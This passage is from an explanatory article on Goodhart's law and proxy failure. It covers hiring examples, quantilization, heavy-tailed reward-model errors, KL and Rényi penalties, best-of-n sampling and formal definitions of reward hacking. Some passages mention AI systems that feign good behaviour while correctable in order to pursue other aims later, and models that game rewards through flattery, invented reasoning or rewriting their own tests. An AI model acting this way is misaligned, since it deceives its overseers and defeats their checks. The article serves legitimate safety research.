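Garrabrant gives a mathematical example in which the goal first improves and then gets worse. The goal and proxy follow an ordinary correlated bell curve, except that no combination outside a large circle is possible. In the hiring case, this limit might exist because job skills and test skills both take practice, and nobody has unlimited time. The top scorer among a few hundred applicants will probably be good at both. With enough applicants, however, the company will find someone with the highest score the limit allows, who has spent all their practice on the test and is only average at the job. Baker's model of bonuses could not produce this rise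 and fall.

Since the trouble comes from pushing too far, one reply is to push less hard in a controlled way. In 2015 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which works as follows:

1. Start from a set of options that are safe on average, such as ordinary applicants.
2. Rank them by the proxy and keep the top fraction f.
3. Choose one of those at random.

Each remaining option is then 1/f times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random choice from the whole set. So if the proxy overestimates a randomly chosen option by c on average (counting underestimates as zero), it overestimates the quantilizer's choice by at most c/f on average.

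Suppose one of the 1,000 applicants would do 100 units of damage, and the test doesn't detect this at all. Hiring at random causes 0.1 units of damage on average. If that applicant also has the highest score, a company that always hires the top scorer suffers all 100 units. A company that picks at random from the top ten suffers at most 10 on average, which is the 0.1 from random hiring divided by 0.01, the fraction of applicants in the top ten. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because choosing from n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

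When nothing is wrong at the extremes, the protection gives worse results on average than picking the top scorer. In the regressional example, a random choice from the top ten applicants has an expected true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the starting set and the estimate of c, and it isn't obvious where either should come from. Lowering f may seem to improve the results until the choices suddenly become very bad.

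### Causal Goodhart

So far the company has only chosen among applicants. Now suppose it wants its present programmers to do better work, and tries to achieve this by raising their test scores. Whether that works depends on why scores and good work go together. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three graphs, in which arrows point from cause to effect:

| Causal graph | What the company changes | Example | Effect on the goal |
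|---|---|---|---|
| goal ← X → score | X, a shared cause | It puts everyone through the same thorough programming course | Improves |
| goal → X → score | X, an intermediary | Good programmers finish more of the questions, so it removes the time limit | None |
| goal → score | The score itself | It marks the tests more generously | None |

The first case is less obviously a failure. Suppose the quality of a person's work is X, their programming education, plus a random error, and their score is X plus another random error. If X and the two errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the correlation between work and score is 0.5. The course brings everyone up to the same high level of X. Work and scores both improve, but the correlation between them falls to zero because only the errors still vary from person to person, and the errors are unrelated.

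Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this is a Goodhart effect because the relationship has collapsed, even though the company is better off. They acknowledge that the outcome need not be worse overall. The harm would come later, if the company kept using the test to decide whom to promote.

Garrabrant notes that causal Goodhart disappears if one only selects and never intervenes. Choosing applicants for their scores doesn't change their ability. But a company that is wrong about the causes can still select badly. If education is the only link between scores and good work, and all the applicants took the same course, the company can't use the test to find out who is better. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this kind of mistake as regressional or extremal, because the company has not changed anything.

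The remedy is to test whether raising the proxy improves the goal before relying on it. For example, the company could coach a random half of its programmers for the test and see whether their work improved. Garrabrant had trouble finding realistic examples of causal Goodhart, because people often avoid naive versions of the mistake. One of his examples is eating caviar to become rich.

### Adversarial Goodhart

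Applicants and recruitment agencies have their own aims and may know how the company chooses. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the company gives these parties an incentive to raise the proxy.

If it doesn't, they call the failure adversarial misalignment. In the version they name after Campbell's law, someone else makes a selection first, knowing which measure the company will use. The models are

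company's score = G_R + X

agent's score = G_A × X,

where G_R is the company's goal, G_A is the agent's goal and X is the error in the company's measure.

Suppose an agency earns more when it places people who took its own training course, and it can tell whose test scores will overstate how well they work. Let G_A be 1 for people who took the course and −1 for everyone else, and let X be 1 for people whose scores will overstate how well they work and −1 for people whose scores will understate it. The agency puts forward only candidates for whom the product of G_A and X is positive, which means course-takers who will score too high and other candidates who will score too low. The company then picks from the high scorers, so it mostly gets people who took the course.

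If the agency had sent everybody, only about half of the high scorers would have taken the course. The agency got what it wanted without training anyone better or changing any results.

In this two-valued version, the company is worse off only if people who took the course are worse programmers. But when the error follows a bell curve, the agency also favours candidates with large errors in either direction, which makes the scores a less precise measure of ability.

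If the company does offer an incentive, such as a fee for every high scorer, Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. There are two subtypes:

- In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the measure that the company had ignored because it never used to vary. An agency paid for high scores could buy the questions and pass them on.
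- In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, but does so in a way that makes a regressional or extremal failure worse. The agency could let everyone take the test ten times and report their best result. With an error of standard deviation 1, this would raise the average score by about 1.5 without any change in ability.

A similar scheme in Hanoi is better documented. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts how French colonial officials, afraid of plague, began paying for dead rats in 1902. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. People soon noticed live rats without tails, which could still breed, and some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

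Garrabrant admits he has no good general remedy for adversarial Goodhart. Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but he doubts it would work against an AI system much more intelligent than its makers. Such a system might behave well while its makers could still correct it, so that it could pursue other aims later.

His other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that nobody can slip in anything else. For example, someone with a complicated plan for reaching Mars could hide something harmful in it, whereas a search for the fastest possible trip would reject any plan with unnecessary parts. But the fastest trip would probably accelerate hard enough to kill the passengers, which is an extremal failure. Garrabrant says this approach is not a good plan.

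### Does regressional failure belong on the list?

A single episode can involve several variants. In the British money case, the 1971 reform is close to causal Goodhart, and the corset produced a cobra effect as banks moved business out of the figures. If luck played any part in how well central banks' preferred definitions of money had performed, that part was regressional Goodhart.

A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, a coach who picks players by height will miss some of the best ones. But height was an imperfect guide before the coach used it, and using it hasn't made it worse. The post calls it obvious that people who can't measure something perfectly won't optimize it perfectly, and suggests keeping the term for failures beyond this unavoidable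 error.

The hiring example shows that whether a relationship weakens under selection depends on which statistical relationship one means. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all applicants but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, because their scores are so close together that luck accounts for most of the remaining differences. But the rule that half of a score is skill holds just as well for the top 1% as for everyone else.

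The post mentions this fall in correlation but says it is probably not what Garrabrant had in mind. It also acknowledges that people may underestimate how often the person with the highest score is not the one with the highest true value. Its main objection seems right, because Goodhart was describing a regularity that breaks down under pressure, and the rule linking scores to skill does not break down. The regressional case still matters because anyone who sees a disappointing result needs to rule out bad luck before blaming a change in behaviour.

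The same post argues that the adversarial category is too broad and suggests ways to divide it. The best possible score may go with behaviour that nobody wanted, or the best score may be fine but the incentives on the way there wrong. For example, an AI agent learning to navigate a room learned to leave immediately, because penalties were common, rewards were hard to reach, and leaving ended the attempt with a score of zero. The agent can also control the reports by which others judge it, as when executives with bonuses for high earnings inflate the accounts.

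Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already said in their paper that the adversarial category needed more work. He had left the category out of a later post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, because it was difficult and he wasn't clear enough about how it worked. In another paper he argued that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. He thought that paper had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped. He responded to the regressional objection mostly by referring readers to his other writing.

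### Replacing the four variants

The four categories also mix descriptions of statistical relationships (regressional and extremal Goodhart) with a description of agents' goals (adversarial Goodhart). In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents an alternative by a colleague at the research group Convergence Analysis that avoids this by treating every failure as a mistaken belief about a causal graph. People may be wrong about which things cause which (structure), the size or shape of an effect (function), or how much chance is involved (randomness).

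In the hiring case, believing that coaching for the test improves programming is an error of structure, and fitting a straight line to a curve is an error of function. Assuming that the scores contain no luck is an error of randomness. Mateusz also distinguishes beliefs that were false when people learned them from beliefs that became false later, either because the world changed or because of people's own actions. Applicants who start buying the questions would count as a change in the world.

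Mateusz disagrees with Manheim and Garrabrant about whether someone who perfectly understands a relationship can still break it by acting. Mateusz argues that, strictly speaking, an action can't break a correct causal graph, so if the relationship breaks, the graph must have left something out. For example, a company planning windmills should have included the windmills' effect on the wind in its graph. They seem to disagree mostly about what counts as understanding a relationship.

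Mateusz counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the result is disappointing and people can then see that they should have acted differently. By that definition, hiring the top scorer is not a failure when the score is the only information available and the errors are ordinary, which supports the objection to the regressional category. But the scheme is too broad in another way, because one of its examples is the belief that planets move in circles, which Kepler corrected. Nobody was trying to optimize anything there, and a classification that includes it covers almost any false belief about causes.

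### A single theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues go further and propose that all these cases have one underlying mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents by means of a proxy. They argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold:

1. The proxy has consequences for the agents.
2. The system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well.

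The agents don't need to understand any of this. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats. One researcher counted 18 newborn opossums that reached a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues treat the race to the teats as a test in which speed stands in for offspring quality. A weak newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier one, and marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms.

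They claim only that there is a pressure toward failure, which other forces may hold back. A firm that rewards its sales staff for the wrong thing will lose money, and may go bankrupt if it does so for too long. They expect the worst and longest-lasting failures where regulators face little pressure themselves, as in some public institutions. In other cases the measure only inflates. If every student's grade rises by the same amount, for instance, grades still show who did better.

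John and colleagues also regroup Garrabrant's four variants. They call the regressional and extremal ones problems of inference, because the world stays the same and only the choice among options changes. They call the causal and adversarial ones problems of control, because somebody's action changes the world. They treat the adversarial variant as a special case of the causal one, which reasonably describes the mechanism but hides a practical difference. A company that finds out that coaching doesn't work can end the problem by stopping the coaching, but a company that replaces a leaked test has to expect applicants to look for the new questions too.

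The theory is not yet very precise. John and colleagues say nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that failure becomes more likely as systems become more complex. They also say it is unclear what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like.

The journal published 20 commentaries alongside the article. In one, Nonacs denied that the newborn marsupials are an example of failure. John and colleagues replied that failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one chooses, and conceded that one can always find a goal for which the proxy has not failed. This makes the theory hard to refute unless whoever applies it names the goal in advance. Another commentator, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, thought the trouble often lies in the goal, because goals such as justice or safety are too abstract for any single measure to capture.

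The psychologist Bruce Burns compared proxies with the mental shortcuts people use to make decisions. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. This is a proxy in a complex system, and it sometimes misleads, but it doesn't seem to get worse with use. Burns attributed this to the fact that a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own. The residents of Hanoi, by contrast, wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats. Burns concluded that proxy failure may sometimes be solved by bringing people's goals closer together instead of looking for a better proxy.

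That would help with adversarial Goodhart and probably with some causal failures, but not with the first two variants. Even if all 1,000 applicants were honest and wanted the company to hire the best person, the winner would still score 4.6 and be worth 2.3, and a score of 95 could mean something the company had never seen among its own staff.

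## How the size of rare errors decides whether more optimization helps

In the hiring example, hiring from a larger pool always yielded a better programmer, because skill made up half of the winning score, however high it was. That result depends on luck following a bell curve. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, stricter selection can stop helping, or even undo the gains from milder selection.

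### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 metres, both people are probably very tall, because height has a light tail. If their fortunes add up to £2 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it, because wealth has a heavy tail. A proxy score is also the sum of two things, the goal and an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, an extremely high score is probably almost all error.

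A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. A bell curve falls faster than any such exponential. A power law such as 1/x³ falls more slowly, so it is heavy-tailed. The Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, lies on the border and does not count as heavy-tailed.

Suppose a language model answers a question many times and half of its answers are correct. A correct answer has a true value of 1 and an incorrect one has a true value of 0. The reward model's score is the true value plus an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the share of correct answers among those that score above a cutoff, which equals their expected true value. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the probability of an error larger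 than x falls roughly as 1/x³ when x is large.

| Cutoff | Bell-curve error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 87% | 80% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 80% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 58% |

To score above 10, an incorrect answer needs an error above 10, while a correct one needs only an error above 9. With a bell curve, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as an error above 10, so nearly every answer that passes is correct. With the heavy-tailed error, it is only 1.4 times as likely, so correctness has little effect on which answers pass. With the Laplace error, the extra point makes a correct answer 4.1 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one at every cutoff in the table, so that column stays at 80%.

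The heavy-tailed proxy is the best of the three at a cutoff of 1 because most of its errors are small, so someone who tested it only with mild selection would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n sampling has the same three outcomes whenever the goal has a maximum and the error is independent of it. As n grows, bell-curve errors take the expected goal to its maximum, Laplace errors take it to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors return it to the average for an unselected answer. In their simulations of up to 512 samples, the goal rose and then fell when the heavy-tailed errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples, although by the theorem it must eventually fall. Errors can therefore be heavy-tailed without making more sampling harmful at any budget that people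 use.

### The weak and strong laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy still tracks the goal among the options it ranks highest. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G the goal and ξ an error independent of G. If ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal over all options is

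ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

They then keep only the top fraction α of options by M and calculate the correlation within that group. It is close to zero under the weak law, so selecting harder is useless, but negative under the strong law, so selecting harder does harm.

| Goal | Error | Correlation among the top scorers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Falls towards zero very slowly | Very weak |
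| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero beyond a certain cutoff | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Becomes negative, then returns to zero | Strong |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the goal | Becomes negative, then returns to zero | Strong |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal | Rises towards 1 | None |

The last row shows that heavy tails aren't always bad. If a few options are enormously valuable and the errors have lighter tails, an extreme score is strong evidence of an extreme value.

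The correlation is negative because, under a power law, errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. In the heavy-tailed example above, errors above a large x average about 1.5x. Incorrect answers that score above 10 therefore average about 15. Correct answers need an error above only 9 to score that high. Such errors average about 13.5, so the correct answers' scores average about 14.5. Among the selected answers, a higher score is a sign that the answer is wrong.

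El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for a bounded goal and a power-law error, the harm can begin once α, the fraction selected, is about as small as ε. With a correlation of 0.9, one can therefore safely select only down to about the top 48%, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With bell curves and a correlation of 0.99, by contrast, the proxy remains informative until one selects roughly the top one in 50 billion.

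The first set of figures is only a rough guide, because the result behind it holds for very small ε. The harm can also start much later if the goal has a power-law tail too. In one such example, ε is 1/256, but the correlation turns negative only at about the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case without assuming a particular error. Each of 100,000 candidate algorithms recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards what the user has already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They built the example by hand and treat it as suggestive only, but it shows how a proxy that underestimates an algorithm's effect on its users could acquire very large errors.

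### When the error depends on the goal

With independent errors, even the most extreme selection only brings the goal back to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and show that the outcome can be much worse. They also redefine the laws by what happens to the goal itself as the cutoff rises:

- **Benign:** the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
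- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The hiring example is benign. The heavy-tailed column in the first table is weak by these definitions, because the share of correct answers returns to 50% rather than zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition would make it strong.

When goal and error jointly follow bell curves, dependence changes little. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high cutoff m,

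expected goal, given a score above m ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus an error. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If everything follows a bell curve, the (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) fraction of a high score comes from the true value on average. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, that is 67% if c is zero, 62% if c is 0.3 and 78% if c is −0.3. The fraction is negative only if a + c is negative, which means the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal from the start. So if everything follows a bell curve and the proxy is positively correlated with the goal, selecting harder always helps.

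The second case combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. The goal averages 1 and cannot go below zero, and the error's density falls as 1/x^b. For a high cutoff m, the expected goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error, so it approaches its minimum of zero as m rises.

With b = 4 and η = 1, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of about 0.65 before any selection, which many people would consider good. But among options with a proxy score above 100, the expected goal value is about one millionth. With b = 5, the error has a lighter tail, but the expected goal value is lower still, at about one hundred-millionth. When the goal and the error depend on each other, comparing how heavy the tails are is not enough to tell which proxy is safer.

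The outcome can be even worse when the goal has no minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. It is enough for the error's tail to be heaviest where the goal is worst.

Heavy tails are not even necessary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Correct answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of incorrect answers vary more, an incorrect answer wins once n is large enough. With bell curves, the two sides draw level at about

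n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers.

Suppose the bell-curve errors of incorrect answers in the first table have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The share of correct answers then peaks at about 72%, near a cutoff of 2. Above a cutoff of 6, the share is 13% instead of 99.7%, which is worse than picking an answer at random. By Yano and colleagues' formula, best-of-n reaches the crossover at about 260 samples. With a standard deviation of 1.2, it would take about 270,000, so a small mistake in estimating the spread can change the safe number of samples by a factor of about 1,000.

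### Why a KL penalty gives no guarantee

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if those errors are heavy-tailed. For any gain in average score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves that gain within that divergence from the reference policy, and its true value may be no higher than the reference policy's.

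The proof constructs the policy, assuming that the reference policy's scores average zero and have a heavy tail. F(t) is the probability of a score above t.

1. Choose a target gain c and a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t from F(t) to c/t, keeping their proportions to each other the same.
3. Lower the probabilities of all other answers slightly to make room.

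The favoured answers score at least t and have probability c/t, so they raise the average score by about c or more. The KL divergence is approximately (c/t) × log( (c/t)/F(t) ), which is less than (c/t) × log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases, while the gain in average score stays at about c or more.

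For example, suppose the scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the first table and c is 10. The average score rises by about 15 in every row below.

| t | Reference probability of a score above t | New probability | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 10 million | 10% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 in 10 billion | 1% | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 2 in 10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2 in 10 quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.003 |

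If the scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, any policy that gained 15 points would need a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

The new policy gives almost the same answers as before, so the true value it achieves hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The outlook is more hopeful when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value also has no upper limit, they prove that the best policy under a KL penalty achieves an ever higher true value as developers weaken the penalty.

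The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, score and divergence will more likely grow together, so the goal might still improve. They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed level. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. Once the exploited errors are huge, the system can score higher within the same divergence limit by sacrificing quality to make them even larger.

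A bounded reward would rule out this kind of failure. But if the goal itself is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are, a cap on the reward would give the system no extra incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the second row of the table, the extreme answers become about 47 million times as likely as before. KL divergence averages the logarithm of such ratios, so a huge change to 1% of the answers raises it only slightly. The Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio, which here is about 13 nats, compared with 0.17 for KL divergence.

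*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy score, provided the score's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. The paper proves a similar limit for best-of-n, which can't make any answer more than n times as likely. Both results only limit the rise in the proxy score, so they don't show that the goal improves.

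To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. They used a stronger reward model's score as the gold reward. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference. Under Rényi penalties, it mostly rose and levelled off. However, they used the same penalty strength β throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the improvement may have come from a stricter penalty rather than a better kind.

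### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts roughly followed bell curves. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens did too.

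Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that a policy producing it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, yet the average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. This is the opposite of the catastrophic case, in which a small divergence brings a large gain. A better search might have found higher scores.

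The tail also depends on which answers a policy gives. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack a reward model with sequences of tokens that need not make sense, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. That doesn't prove a heavy tail in the formal sense, but it suggests that scores that start out light-tailed may not stay that way during training.

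In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the other results, because their scores have a fixed maximum and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to that maximum.

Light-tailed scores offer only limited reassurance. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a type of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all involving programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. In one of the six, which used a Starling 7B reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with taking a single answer.

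Yano and colleagues looked at a larger set, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but for most reward models the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This pattern makes best-of-n fail even when the scores follow bell curves.

### Checking the assumptions

A finite sample can't establish how a distribution's tail behaves beyond the sampled values. A model that reads texts of limited length can receive only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that optimization reaches.

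Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the goal's range. A fault that affects one answer in a million can therefore change the result for n = 1,000 by at most 0.1% of that range. Developers who have tested a reward model on 1,000 answers per prompt have some evidence about best-of-1,000, but not about best-of-a-million. Reinforcement learning is harder to test because it can make an answer common that the reference policy would almost never have given.

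The shape of the score distribution is also weak evidence about the scores' errors. Raising every score to the ninth power makes the tail much heavier but keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-n picks the same ones. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of scores in the tail did not help predict where a lower n would improve results. Whether the top-scoring answers were correct did predict it, and simple accuracy at ranking answers worked about as well. Both measures require someone to check answers against the true goal, which is easy for arithmetic but may be impossible for advice.

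Yano and colleagues try to do without such checks. They fit two bell curves to the scores, assume that the higher one represents correct answers, and stop sampling when their formula predicts that more samples would do harm. This improved accuracy on problems where best-of-n eventually got worse. But the method relies on the reward model being right on average, and they acknowledge that it may not work when the scores are far from bell-shaped.

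The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is probably the least realistic. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing small reward models eventually lowered the gold score, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors depend on the goal, since answers that exploit a reward model may also have features that people dislike. They say the reward models in Gao's experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

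## Formal definitions of reward hacking

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for many things. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to long-winded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and coding agents that rewrite their own tests, all of which raise a score without serving the goal. Proving anything about reward hacking requires a definition that specifies how far performance on the true goal must fall, compared with what, and whether training must actually find the bad behaviour. Five papers define it differently on these points, so a proxy that is unacceptable under one definition can be acceptable under another.

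### Leaving part of the goal out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that is incomplete. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy they give to a robot mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

- the person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s;
- a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, makes the attributes compete, because raising any of them uses more of the resource;
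- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the robot changes the world gradually, and the proxy eventually gets as high as the limit allows.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1, diversity and wellbeing start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

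| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because revenue and engagement start so low. After the halfway point, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility, and the last 0.1-point gain lowers it by nearly 2 points.

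The central theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. If the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is bounded for every u, any large enough change leads to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below u. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some u, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for a bounded set. If the four attributes only had to add up to 20, the robot could trade one for another indefinitely and utility would stay at 20.

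One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy omits, so that a gain in the proxy is always a real gain. In the example, this would be safe but useless, because keeping diversity and wellbeing fixed at 7 leaves no attention for anything else.

The other is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals the person works out which attributes currently yield the most utility per unit of resource and puts only those in the proxy. At the start these are revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worthwhile, and the person switches the robot off. Each round is guaranteed to help if the robot wastes no resources, acts slowly compared with the updates, and does not interfere with the updates. A wasteful robot might ruin diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, so the only safe choice with such a robot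 is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies does better still. If the robot may trade only the most worthwhile attribute against the least worthwhile one, with everything else fixed, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. (This assumes that returns diminish smoothly.)

Updating the proxy is difficult because the person must know enough to compare all the attributes in each new state, including the ones they left out. Someone who could do that would have had less need for an incomplete proxy in the first place.

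### Any disagreement between two rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) wanted a result that did not depend on diminishing returns. They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each, and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. The return J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

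Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a disagreement.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. Small errors in the values can also be harmless. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic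 and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen.

These verdicts assume that the robot makes a definite choice. Randomness changes them, as an example with three policies, A, B and C, shows:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 40%, otherwise C | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The proxy is unhackable among A, B and C, though it doesn't distinguish B from C. But the mixed policy in the last row has a higher proxy return than B and a lower true return, so allowing it makes the pair of reward functions hackable.

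The same argument applies to every nontrivial proxy that ranks policies differently from a nontrivial true reward. A reward is trivial if it gives all policies the same return. Suppose two nontrivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Rescale the returns so that these two policies get 1 and 0 under each reward. A policy that plays the best one with probability δ and the worst one otherwise gets δ under both rewards. Now take any other policy, and say it gets α under one reward and β under the other. If α and β differ, choose a δ between them. One reward then ranks the policy above the mixture and the other ranks it below, which contradicts the assumption. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the table, B gets 0.5 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards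 rank B and the mixture with δ = 0.4 in opposite orders.

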